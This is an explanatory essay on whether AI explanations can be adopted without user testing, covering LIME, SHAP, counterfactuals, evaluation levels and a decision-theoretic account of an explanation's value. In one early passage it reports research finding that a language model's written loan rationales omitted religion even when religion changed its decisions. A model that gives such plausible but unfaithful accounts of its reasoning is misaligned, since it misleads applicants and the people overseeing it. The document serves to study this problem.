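# Can AI explanations be adopted without testing whether they help their users?

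## What AI explanations are, who uses them, and what makes one good

An AI explanation is information for a person about why an AI model produced an output, or about how the model behaves. People need explanations because engineers train most current models on data instead of writing rules that someone could read. Training produces a mathematical function, sometimes with billions of adjustable numbers, that turns an input such as a loan application into an output such as a refusal. A method or system that produces explanations is called an explainer, and explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field concerned with building and studying explainers.

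Global explanations describe a model's overall behavior, and local explanations cover a single output. A few models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, a separate method has to produce an explanation after training, called a post-hoc explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

A refused loan application shows how much explanations of the same output can differ. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has an account balance of $4,000. A bank's model rejects her application based on those three figures.

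Feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a score for how far it pushed the model toward its output. For this applicant the list might put account balance first, then income, then age. A well-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME makes a large number of altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and records the outputs. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and reports the weights. In symbols, the explanation of an application *x* is

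ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here *f* is the bank's model and *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models. *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* in the neighborhood of *x* defined by πₓ, and Ω penalizes complexity. A longer list can lower *L* by matching the model more closely, but it is harder to take in, so it raises Ω.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, produces a similar-looking list with a different method. It treats the features as players in a cooperative game and credits each with its average contribution to the result. For images, attribution produces a heatmap, which uses color to mark the regions that mattered most. If the bank's model took a scanned payslip as input, the explanation would be the payslip with some patches highlighted.

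A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example was also a loan. The lender refused someone with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same person with £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the output, with everything else held constant. For the 32-year-old, the bank's counterfactual is a balance of $14,000.

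She would probably treat that as advice, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Günther and colleagues point out that she would be assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the figure will still hold when she is two years older. A correct counterfactual guarantees neither, because it identifies one point where the model's output differs and gives no information about the points around it. Sokol and Flach (2020) warn in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that a suggested change can flip a model's output without supporting any causal conclusion, so the applicant should not infer that a low balance makes people default.

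An explainer can also retrieve similar past cases. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan officer who checks a model's recommendation by looking at earlier applicants who resembled the current one. The demonstration in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which covers an IBM toolkit of the same name, shows similar past customers next to their repayment outcomes.

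Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out a rationale in prose. For the refused applicant, this might be a paragraph about debts that are too high for her income. Such text can be fluent and specific yet omit something that affected the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, refused one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Both rationales discussed the same ratio of debt to income, but the refusal treated it as an insurmountable concern and the approval treated it as a minor one. Across 2,500 applications, the versions with a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed between versions, only 12.4 percent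 of responses gave religion as a reason. The average effect is small, so religion changed few of these decisions, but an applicant could not tell from the text whether hers was among them.

Researchers also try to read explanations from a model's internals, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those numbers up into separate features, which people then try to label. Applied to the refused application, it might find an active feature for low savings, or one for the applicant's race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were alike except for a name associated with Black or with White Americans. Approval rates were equal. But inside the main model they studied, Google's Gemma 3, the difference between the two groups grew through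 almost all the layers, and the sparse autoencoder's features could not isolate it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) was more successful with hiring. It identified directions in the models' internal numbers that tracked race and gender, and neutralizing them reduced gaps in interview rates from as high as 12 percent to below 2.5 percent. The models' written reasoning did not reveal some of these biases.

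### Who uses them

Four groups have a stake in the refused application. The developer who built the model wants to find its faults. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow its recommendation. The applicant has to live with the result, and Wachter and colleagues say an explanation might help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change. An auditor, such as a regulator, cares less about this case than about whether the whole system complies with the law.

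Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, instead divide users by expertise into AI novices, data experts and AI experts. For the loan, dividing users by task seems more useful, because the officer and the applicant may know equally little about AI and still need different things from an explanation.

An attribution list can help a developer find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. Although the model was right 94 percent of the time on posts held back from training, the lists showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. A developer of the bank's model could catch a similar fault if, for example, an application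 number appeared among the top features.

US law requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, and many lenders take those reasons from the top of a SHAP or LIME list. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether acting on such reasons could get applicants approved. They trained models on public credit data and listed up to four features for each refused person. Then they ran the model on values the person could feasibly reach, to see whether changing any one listed feature would turn the refusal into an approval. With a logistic regression model (a standard weighted-sum method) and data on home-equity credit, 77 percent of the SHAP lists and 93 percent of the LIME lists contained no feature that would do this.

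Part of that failure was due to the model rather than the explainer. Of the people refused, 22 percent had no way to get approved, and another 37 percent needed to change two or more features together. Even a perfect list of single changes could therefore have helped only 41 percent. SHAP's lists included a workable feature for a little over half of that 41 percent, and LIME's for fewer than one in five.

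The features on such a list may be real reasons for the refusal without helping the applicant. If age comes near the top, the developer has learned something important about the model, but the applicant can't change her age. Even a feature that she can change may mislead her, because the list does not show which way to change it. In another of the datasets, Cheon and colleagues found a person with a monthly income of 4,100 whom the model would approve only if that income fell by 581 or more. A developer would want to know about this at once, but an applicant who saw "monthly income" in a letter would presumably try to earn more.

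### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

What makes an explanation good depends on what someone uses it for, and researchers have separated several qualities that people often confuse in ordinary speech. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed) from plausibility (how convincing it seems to people). Utility, or usefulness, is how much the explanation improves a given user's results on a given task, compared with having no explanation. An explanation's utility for the loan officer deciding on applications may be quite different from its utility for the applicant planning her next two years.

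The paragraph about debt and income was plausible but unfaithful because it left out religion, which had changed the outcome. An attribution list with age at the top can be faithful but have no utility for an applicant who wants to know what to do.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's output is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because they trust the output when the highlights look sensible and distrust it when they look silly. Yet the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output. A milder form of this could occur wherever an explainer's results happen to look better when the model is right.

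*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as its power to convince people of the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A convincing explanation of a mistake encourages people to follow the AI's advice when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. It may also leave people believing that they understand a system when they do not. Sokol and Vogt (2024) raise this danger in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* as an objection to judging explanations by users' own reports.

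Each quality needs its own kind of test. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. In one common test of faithfulness, researchers delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes. Neither procedure measures utility, because doing so requires a user, a task and a comparison.

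### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted the possible tests of explanations into three levels in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They wrote that much of the field at the time still worked on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it".

- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. A researcher computes a score, such as the length of the applicant's attribution list or the closeness of LIME's weighted sum to the bank's model. A score that stands in for usefulness in this way is a proxy measure.
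- **Human-grounded evaluation** puts people to work on a simplified task. Volunteers might see an application with its explanation and predict the model's output. Their success rate measures simulatability, or how well a person can predict the model after seeing explanations. They might also have to work out what change would reverse the output.
- **Application-grounded evaluation** tests real users on their real task. Loan officers would decide on actual applications with and without the explanations, and the researcher would compare the results. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations that people write for one another. This is the most direct test of utility and also the most expensive, and few papers attempt it.

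Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed scores were reasonable for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Their main condition was that someone should already have validated the proxy with people. For example, a list's brevity is evidence of its usefulness only if shorter lists have turned out to help. Generalizing from simplified tasks to real ones also needs evidence. Sokol and Vogt note that tests with domain experts on real tasks can give very different results from simplified setups.

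Computed tests can be stronger evidence against an explanation than for it. The calculations on credit data involved no borrowers, but they showed that some applicants could not win approval by changing any single item on their list. Even if every list had included an item that worked, the calculations would not have shown whether applicants understood the letter, picked the right item and acted on it.

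### What it means to adopt an explanation

Whether explanations "can be adopted" without such tests is several questions, one of which is the factual question of whether people use untested explanations. Günther and colleagues call SHAP one of the most widely used post-hoc methods and attribute this to its ease of use and its ability to work with any model. Those are good reasons for a developer to install it, but they have no bearing on whether people who read its output make better decisions.

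An explanation can stay in use for reasons unrelated to whether it helps people. A lender with a legal duty to send reasons will keep sending them regardless of what applicants think of them. A loan officer who finds the highlighted features a waste of time may stop looking at them, even while the bank's software continues to display them.

Wide or long use of an explanation does not show that anyone is justified in relying on it. The evidence needed for that depends on what the person relies on the explanation to do. A bank that wants its officers to approve fewer bad loans needs evidence of utility, and might reasonably accept a display that achieves this without being very faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a different case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Because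 that belief has legal consequences, they suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Better decisions on average would not justify the judge in treating the stated reasons as the real ones.

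## Arguments for and against judging explanations by their usefulness

A bank and a judge can need different things from the same explanation, so it makes little sense to ask whether the explanation is good without asking who will use it. Many researchers go further and argue that usefulness is the right standard for judging explanations in general. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Explaining is something that someone does for someone else.
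2. People want explanations for particular purposes, such as repairing a model or contesting a refusal.
3. An explanation's success therefore depends on who receives it and what they want it for.
4. So until someone has tried a method on its intended users, nobody has shown that it explains anything to them.

Few people dispute that explanations have an audience and a purpose. Most of the disagreement is about whether this means explanations must be tested with users, since a researcher might be able to work out what users need, or check that an explanation is correct, without involving them.

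### Explanations as answers to questions

Philosophers were debating the audience's role in explanation long before explaining machine learning became a concern. In 1983 Peter Achinstein defined explaining as trying to make someone else understand something by answering a question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* illustrates his view with a power cut. Someone who asks why the electricity has gone off usually wants to get it back on, so answering with the equations of electromagnetism would be correct but inappropriate. Achinstein also thought that a correct figure could fail to explain. If the question is how fast light travels, "186,000 miles per second" is just a very large number to most people, whereas "seven and a half times around the Earth in one second" gives them something to compare it with.

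Achinstein's definition of explanation depends on what the speaker intends, which leaves open whether the listener learns anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that acts of explaining can produce beliefs, but objects that Achinstein does not separate the acts likely to produce knowledge from the rest. This is the distinction that matters for a bank's refusal letter, and testing the letter on applicants would be one way to draw it.

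Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and wrote the question as a triple:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the fact being asked about. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. In the loan example, the topic is that the model refused the applicant. She may be asking why it refused her rather than approving her, or why it refused her rather than her sister, and these questions have different answers. Her relevance relation might include only things she can change, which would exclude her age, though a developer's would include it.

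Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give a simple example in which the alternative the asker has in mind matters. If someone wonders why Mr. Jones opened the window instead of turning on the air conditioning, "Because he was hot" is a poor explanation, since being hot would account for either.

Van Fraassen evaluated answers in three ways: how probable the stated reason is, how strongly it favors the fact being explained over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. He illustrated the third with a university that admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men because women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. "Janet applied in history" is a better answer to why the university rejected Janet than "Janet is a woman", because once we know the department, her sex no longer affects the probability that she was rejected. None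 of the three criteria measures what the person asking manages to do with the answer. His theory therefore supports the claim that a good explanation depends on someone's question, but it does not imply that only a trial with users can identify one.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, without limits on what counts as relevant, almost anything could explain almost anything. An applicant who believed in astrology could accept a true statement about her star sign as the reason she was refused. One obvious limit for AI systems is that a reason should have affected the model's output.

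Stating the question in full also helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that apparent dependence on context sometimes disappears once the missing part is explicit. For example, the question "Why did the model refuse this application rather than approve it, considering only inputs that the applicant can change?" has the same answer whoever asks it, and a computer can check that answer. But only testing with applicants can show whether this is the question they have and whether they understand the answer.

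Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, tried to build Achinstein's theory into software. They took an IBM credit-approval system with a fixed explanation and added overviews that users could explore, organized around general questions such as why, how and what for. In a study with more than 100 participants, the extended version was more effective than the fixed explanation (p = 0.036). This is modest evidence that answering more of people's questions helps them. It is a weak test of Achinstein's theory in particular, because the benefit could have come from letting people explore.

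### From purposes to tests

Miller and colleagues thought that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They took their subtitle, "Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum", from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers doing the same. As a rough check, they went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of 17 papers on the topic, 14 presented something that their researchers could have evaluated, and only four of those used data from studies of human behavior. Miller and colleagues did not think every paper needed such a study, and they accepted proxy measures, especially for methods at an early stage.

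Psychologists have found that people care more about whether an explanation is useful and relevant than about how likely the stated cause is to be true, and that they disproportionately favor simple explanations over more probable ones. This supports the idea that people want explanations for a purpose. But it also makes their approval unreliable, because someone who prefers a simple explanation to a likely one may well approve of a false one.

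*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations should be judged by whether they serve their function for a given audience. It bases this on a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people were satisfied with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but carry no information about the decision. If a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, its developer wants to know how it interpreted its inputs, its passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. All three might accept the same vague statement, even though it would tell none of them what they want to know.

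In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) argue against measuring trust. They say explanations have no intrinsic value, and there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. They liken explanations to charts, which people judge by what readers can do with them. In their view, trust should come later, as people find that a system works. A designer who aims for trust directly may produce more of it than the system warrants.

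Davis and colleagues prefer to test usefulness with an experiment in which everyone performs the same task, but a randomly chosen group does so without the explanation. The main comparison is between people who have the model's output and people who have the output plus the explanation. The scores of people alone and of the model alone provide context. If the two main groups do not differ significantly, Davis and colleagues consider the claim of usefulness falsified. That seems too strict for a small experiment, which can easily miss a real benefit. A safer conclusion would be that the claim still lacks support.

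In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) offers a more general framework, describing XAI as a search for instruments that explain a topic *t* to a stakeholder *s* in order to achieve a goal *g*. On his account, people ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers that goal. The topic must be specified as well as the stakeholder, because one person can want several things explained. An applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the bank refused her and how its model works, and would need a different explanation for each.

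The framework can rule out some explanations without a trial, through analysis of the method and the goal. Counterfactuals seem suitable for showing an applicant grounds to contest a refusal. But Buchholz cites work showing that they do not account for causal relationships in the real world, where she would have to act, and he concludes that nobody should use them to tell her how to get approved in the future. It is harder to settle by analysis whether counterfactuals help people contest refusals, because that depends on what applicants notice, understand and do.

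Buchholz adds that nobody can assess an explanation until someone has specified its purpose in enough detail. He criticizes the European Union's data protection law and its draft AI Act for requiring transparency without saying in enough detail what it is for.

### Foundations and actionability

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) revive the argument and extend it to the research field itself. They complain that researchers have been developing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve, and support this with a count of recent papers and a survey of practitioners. They ask for explicit definitions, stated properties, evaluation suited to the task, and a way for the explanation to lead to some action. One of their examples is a heatmap that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist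 had already found the lesion, and the heatmap does not affect diagnosis or treatment, it adds little.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want to give work on new methods lower priority, not halt it, and they answer three objections to this. One is that the field is too young for foundations, and that theories about today's methods would be wasted effort because many of those methods are broken. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations, which would apply to future methods too.

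Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods can help practitioners now. Advocates of clear principles reply that such principles would bring larger gains in the long run, but they offer little evidence for this forecast. Most of the practitioners in their own survey reported that existing methods had helped them, although people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

A more serious objection comes from history. Deep learning, the approach behind most current AI, succeeded through trial and error while theory lagged behind, and explanation methods might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could see their predictions getting more accurate, while XAI has no such clear signal of progress. It would be hard to improve anything by trial and error without a way to recognize an improvement, and this is probably their best argument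 for measuring usefulness.

It is less clear what the signal should be. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026), one of the coauthors, hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that became a shared benchmark for computer vision. The joint paper rejects a universal benchmark for tests with people, because tasks and users differ too much. Srinivas also says that a paper need not meet every item on the coauthors' checklist, and that their own papers don't. He is least willing to relax the item that claims should be falsifiable.

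*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to interpretability research, which includes attempts to understand the internals of models. It calls such research actionable if its insights lead people to take actions they would not otherwise have taken, in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability. Those people may be developers changing the model, so an insight can be actionable even if the model's users never see an explanation.

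Actionability varies along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to a full implementation. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. A detailed but untried proposal for cheaper training would be high in concreteness and low in validation. Orgad and colleagues give researchers a six-part checklist: define a goal, identify an audience, propose concrete actions, test them, use realistic settings, and judge success by actionability.

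Under the last item, interpretability methods should beat ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the instructions to a language model or training it further. Orgad and colleagues report that these alternatives often did better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. A method may therefore not be worth adopting even if it is more useful than doing nothing.

Orgad and colleagues also respond to critics who think this research should aim only at safety, and who worry that improving performance could make AI more dangerous. They prefer a broader standard that covers both safety and performance. Other critics doubt that interpretability can be actionable at all. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of an advantage, but point to existing successes and to how young the field is.

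### Whether faithfulness comes first

An explanation makes a claim about a model, and on one view a false claim misinforms people even if it helps them. This is the main reason for putting faithfulness first, and it is why Jacovi and Goldberg insist that neither users' approval nor their performance should count as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They also exclude comparisons with the reasons people give for the right answer, because the model may have reached its output differently, and an explanation method should be able to show that.

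Gilpin and colleagues describe a case in which judging explanations by users' approval would favor the wrong one. A heatmap of a cancer image might highlight the name of the hospital, because the model has learned to associate certain hospitals with the disease. A doctor would probably find this absurd and prefer a heatmap that highlights the tissue. But the heatmap highlighting the hospital's name accurately shows what the model relied on, so it is more useful to a developer looking for the fault.

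Defenders of usefulness can accept all of this. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that faithfulness is usually necessary, but say it is rarely sufficient. An explanation can be true to the model but too coarse to help. They also note that faithfulness can be tested in several ways, such as by randomizing the model's parameters or altering its inputs, and that a method can pass some tests and fail others. Which test matters depends on what the explanation is for.

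Although users cannot establish how faithful an explanation is, Jacovi and Goldberg themselves allow users' purposes to help determine how faithful it needs to be. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and they think a strictly faithful one will probably never exist. They propose instead to measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input, in order to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice".

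### Research without a user

Some researchers study the internals of models to understand them, as a biologist might study a cell. The computer scientist David Bau defended them in 2025, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful, so curiosity is a reasonable guide. Judging each result by its immediate usefulness could eliminate work that later applications will depend on.

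Orgad and colleagues give their own example, a 2021 finding by Geva and colleagues that certain layers of a language model could be understood as a memory that stores keys and values. Geva and colleagues recommended no action based on it, but other researchers later used it to develop ways to edit what a model has learned without retraining it. A strict test of usefulness in 2021 would have missed the finding's later value, although successes are easier to recall than findings that nobody used.

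Neither of the 2026 papers proposes such a strict test. Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their criticism at methods that are supposed to help stakeholders, and largely exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible, but don't require every project to have an application. This seems right, but the exemption covers only the scientific claim. If a company builds the same technique into a product and says the product will help doctors, it needs evidence that doctors benefit.

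### Performance without explanation

People often rely on things they can't explain. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. The philosophers Alex John London (2019) and Maya Krishnan (2020) argued that tested performance can justify using an AI system in the same way. On this view, a hospital should ask for evidence that a diagnostic model is accurate, and may not need an explanation.

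According to Buchholz, Krishnan considers explainability a means to other ends, such as safety or avoiding discrimination. Talking about explainability can hide those ends, and naming them directly allows more ways to reach them. For example, a bank worried about discrimination could compare its approval rates for different groups. Davis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experimental design. If the model alone outperforms every combination of model and person, the result may favor full automation, even if the explanation helped the people who saw it.

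One reply is that a performance test covers only the conditions tested. The classifier that sorted posts about religion relied on message headers, which its high score did not show. LIME exposed this. More varied testing might have done so too, but someone would first have had to suspect the headers.

Explanations can also help people outperform the model. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which people identified tree species from pictures of leaves. Those who had only the model's output did about as well as the model alone, which suggests that they were following it. Those who also had an explanation did better than both the model and the people without explanations. A single experiment can't show that this is typical.

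Accuracy can't serve every purpose. An applicant who thinks the bank used the wrong income figure needs information about her own case. Learning that the model is right 95 percent of the time will not help her find the error.

Krishnan's argument extends the argument from usefulness. If explanations matter because of what they help people achieve, they have to be compared with other ways of achieving it, including better testing and simpler warnings. An experiment that only compares an explanation with no explanation can't show whether the explanation works better than those alternatives.

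### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt propose a compromise between computed tests and studies with users. They argue that an explainer combines an algorithm that extracts information from a model, a presentation of that information, and a process of communicating it to someone. These parts have different jobs, so each needs a different test. Computed measures can establish whether the algorithm's results are correct, but only studies with users can show whether a chart or a sentence conveys those results.

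They compare this with software engineering, where programmers test single components, then groups of them, then the complete program, and finally check whether it meets its users' needs. With LIME, a researcher could separately check how it represents the loan application, generates altered copies, and fits the weighted sum. The researcher would next test whether people can read the resulting list correctly, and then whether loan officers do better when they use the whole system at work.

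Separate tests make failures easier to diagnose. If officers decide badly with a LIME list, the list may be wrong, or it may be right but confusing, and a single test of the whole system can't show which. Separate tests also reduce the number of user studies needed. Sokol and Vogt say that a new algorithm for producing counterfactuals needs only computed tests, because researchers have already tested that type of explanation with people.

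Skipping a user study is harder to justify for a bank than for a researcher. Sokol and Vogt warn that results from user studies do not necessarily carry over to other settings. People in an experiment may understand a counterfactual well, while an applicant takes hers as a promise that the bank will approve her in two years. A researcher who has improved the algorithm can reasonably publish without a new user study, but the bank would still need the final test, with its own applicants and letters.

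### Whether a false explanation can be useful

Sokol and Vogt consider it a wasted effort to give a correct explanation that is ineffective, and dangerous to give an effective one that is incorrect. Yet an incorrect explanation can also raise performance, as the random highlights do in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment. Such highlights can coherently be called useful, but the source of their benefit is worth examining.

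The highlights help because their appearance happens to indicate whether the output is correct. A label reading "probably right" or "probably wrong" would give users the same information without any false claim about which words the model relied on. The highlights are therefore useful as a warning, but this usefulness is no evidence that they explain anything.

The pragmatic philosophers Achinstein and van Fraassen both made explanation depend on the person asking, but neither allowed good effects to turn a false answer into a good one. Achinstein's explainer tries to give someone knowledge of a correct answer, and for van Fraassen, "because A" is a true answer only if A is true. Anyone who relies on their theories to argue for judging explanations by their usefulness has to accept this restriction too.

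Sokol and Vogt give an underground rail map as an example of simplification. It shows the stops and where to change trains but ignores distance and direction. A passenger who used it to plan a walk would go wrong, but it is accurate about the stops and connections it is meant to show. Many simplified explanations of AI models could be acceptable in the same way, provided that users know what has been left out.

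Moshkovitz and colleagues require explanations to be faithful except when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The random highlights would fit that exception, but they could stop working if the bank retrained its model. Sensible highlights might no longer accompany correct outputs, and a bank that had measured only its officers' performance would not know to check for this. Explanations also tend to get reused. An officer who has made better decisions with the highlights might copy the highlighted words into a refusal letter, and the applicant would then spend two years trying to fix something that had no effect on the decision.

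## Calculating what an explanation could be worth to a decision-maker

Suppose an experiment of the kind Davis and colleagues recommend finds that doctors score two points higher with an explanation than without one. That would be a good result if the most anyone could gain on the task were three points, but a poor one if it were thirty. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) sets out a way to calculate the possible gain using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty.

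### The decision and the ideal agent

A decision task in their framework consists of a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world, a utility function and a prior. The utility function u(a, s) scores action *a* when the state is *s*. The prior gives the probability of each state before anyone looks at the particular case.

In the main example, a doctor decides whether to biopsy a patient. Biopsying an ill patient scores 1 and biopsying a healthy one scores 0. Doing no biopsy scores a constant ε, between 0 and 1, whatever the patient's condition, because nobody observes the condition without a biopsy. The expected score from a biopsy is the probability that the patient is ill, so the doctor should do the biopsy when that probability is higher than ε. This utility function is crude because it treats missing an illness as no worse than correctly leaving a healthy patient alone.

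Whatever the doctor can see before deciding is the signal, V. Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal agent who knows exactly how often each signal goes with each state. This agent sees the signal, updates the prior by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is

R(V) = E over v of [ max over a of E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ]

An ideal agent with no signal has to treat every case alike, and its average score is R(∅) = max over a of E[ u(a, s) ]. R(V), the ideal agent's average score given V, is an upper limit on what a doctor with the same information could achieve on average.

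### Three values for one explanation

Suppose 40 of 100 patients are ill and ε is 0.5. Each patient's scan shows one of two patterns. Pattern A appears in 50 patients, 35 of whom are ill, and pattern B appears in the other 50, 5 of whom are ill.

An agent who knows only the prior should biopsy nobody, since that scores 0.50 and biopsying everyone scores 0.40. An agent who sees the patterns biopsies all of A and none of B. That earns 35 points from A and 25 from B, an average of 0.60. The difference is the theoretic value of explanation, where X stands for the features of the case:

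Δ(theoretic) = R(X) − R(∅) = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

This formula measures how much anyone could gain by telling these patients apart, and it does not depend on any particular explanation. If the result is close to zero, the task is unsuitable for testing explanations of any kind.

Now add a real doctor. Without an explanation she biopsies 30 patients with pattern A, of whom 21 are ill, and 10 with pattern B, of whom one is ill. She scores 0.52. The human-complementary value is what remains to be gained after taking her own judgment into account:

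Δ(complementary) = R(X) − R(Aᴴ) = 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08

R(Aᴴ) is the score of an ideal agent who sees only the doctor's decisions. Here it equals her own score. Of the patients she biopsies, 55 percent are ill, compared with 30 percent of those she doesn't, so the agent has no reason to overrule her. The two scores would differ for a doctor who reliably picked the wrong patients. She would score badly, but an ideal agent could do very well by reversing her decisions.

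Finally, the hospital gives her an explanation. She now biopsies 40 patients with pattern A, 28 of them ill, and the same 10 with pattern B. Her score rises to 0.54. The behavioral value of explanation is the difference that having it makes to people's average score, B:

Δ(behavioral) = B(with) − B(without) = 0.54 − 0.52 = 0.02

| Who decides | Ill patients biopsied | Healthy patients biopsied | No biopsy | Average score |
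|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent, prior only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Doctor alone | 22 | 18 | 60 | 0.52 |
| Doctor with explanation | 29 | 21 | 50 | 0.54 |
| Ideal agent, sees pattern | 35 | 15 | 50 | 0.60 |

The explanation has provided a quarter of the available 0.08. The doctor now does as many biopsies as the ideal agent, but the table shows that she loses the rest of the 0.08 by doing ten of them on patients with pattern B who should not have been biopsied and by still missing ten patients with pattern A.

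Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the values in this order and running the experiment only if the theoretic and complementary values are large enough. They tried this on hospital records, using chest scans as the features and blood tests for heart trouble to determine who was ill. They simulated the doctors' decisions by applying rules to radiologists' written reports. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the prior-only score. The complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that the simulated decisions contained almost no useful information, but this figure may reflect the rules more than the radiologists.

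### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

The most striking result in the framework is Proposition 1. Let Ŷ be the model's prediction and Z an explanation computed from the features and the prediction. Then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An agent who has the features and the prediction can work out what the explanation would be, and so can follow any strategy that uses it. Being given the explanation therefore can't raise the agent's best score, and it can't lower it either, because the agent is free to ignore it. Guo and colleagues derive this result from the statistician David Blackwell's 1953 theorem that a processed or scrambled version of a signal (a "garbling") is never worth more than the original. The result still holds when the explanation method includes random steps, such as LIME's choice of altered copies, because random noise contains no information about who is ill.

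By the same reasoning, an ideal agent who sees all the model's inputs gains nothing from the model's prediction. The proposition applies to attribution lists, heatmaps and examples of similar past cases, whether or not they are faithful.

Anyone who hopes that such an explanation will improve decisions therefore assumes that people don't fully use the information they already have. This is usually a safe assumption. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measured this on data from 5,524 people who had judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions alone contained about 65 percent of the available value. People's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent, and their judgments after seeing the AI's predictions contained about 30 percent, less than half the value in the predictions alone.

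The proposition rests on strong assumptions, so it doesn't show that explanations are useless. The agent has to see every input the model uses. A doctor without access to the lab results could learn something about them from an attribution list. The agent also has to know how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related, which real users seldom do. An applicant knows her own income and balance but not how the bank's model treats other combinations of the two, so a counterfactual gives her new information. Guo and colleagues write that offering an explanation "assumes irrationality", but it seems too harsh to call users irrational for not knowing how a bank's model works.

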